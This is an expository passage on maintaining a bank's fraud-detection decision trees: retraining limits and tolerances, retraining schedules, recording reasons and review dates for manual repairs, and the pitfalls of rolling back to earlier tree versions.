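How long a limit delays adaptation depends on its form. If the bank retrains every quarter on that quarter's payments alone, each update with a γ of 2 closes a third of the remaining gap in the leaf where the average cost rose from 10 euros to 30. Closing 90% of the original gap then takes six updates, or 18 months. With a γ of 0.5, it takes three updates.

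A tolerance reacts faster because it compares each tree with the best candidate on the current data. If thieves change their habits and the old tree becomes clearly worse, that tree no longer qualifies. But the three extra errors the bank allowed in 1,000 payments could all be early examples of an expensive new fraud. If most of the stored payments are from before the change, even the best candidate will be out of date.

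The bank can also limit how often it retrains. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues forecast how a model's performance will change and weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of waiting. Their method consistently beat existing ones on seven datasets. The bank could include the operator's rereading time in the cost of retraining.

It still makes sense to block revisions that only reorder the tests, because they don't help the bank catch new fraud and the operator would have to learn a new tree. The choice is harder when a revision improves decisions but also rewrites the tree. Then the size of the improvement matters, and so does whether it comes from recent payments.

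### Versions, reasons and expiry dates

CoExplain records every insertion, update and removal in a history of the program's edits. For a repair, the bank also needs to record why somebody made it. An entry for leaf 5 might read: "Changed from hold to pass on 4 May, because fraud labels from before April include customers who missed a phone call. Review on 31 August, or as soon as more than 5 payments in a month prove fraudulent." If the original complaint is attached, someone who takes over later can check whether the reason still applies. The limit of five payments would trigger a review once the outcomes of September's payments arrived, long before retraining changed the leaf.

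A repair's expiry date is safer if it prompts a review than if it deletes the repair automatically. If the repair lapsed on 31 August and the old labels were still in the data, the original fault could return, but a repair that continued unless somebody objected might last for years. On the review date, a program can replay the payments since May with and without the repair and show the operator the differences.

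Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest way to undo a harmful revision, but it also removes every repair made since that version. If a bad revision arrives on 10 June and the bank restores the tree from 1 June, the bank loses a repair made on 5 June unless it has stored that repair separately and applies it again.

The saved version has to include the tree, the definitions of its conditions, and the components that evaluate them. SemTree's old tree was right on fewer than half of the test cases when a new judge evaluated its conditions, so restoring a tree without its judge may do more harm than the revision did. The old component may no longer be available, for example because an outside provider has withdrawn it. Even a complete rollback can bring back a version that no longer suits current fraud. If the bank restored its August tree in October, it would also restore the leaf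 that thieves had learned to use.
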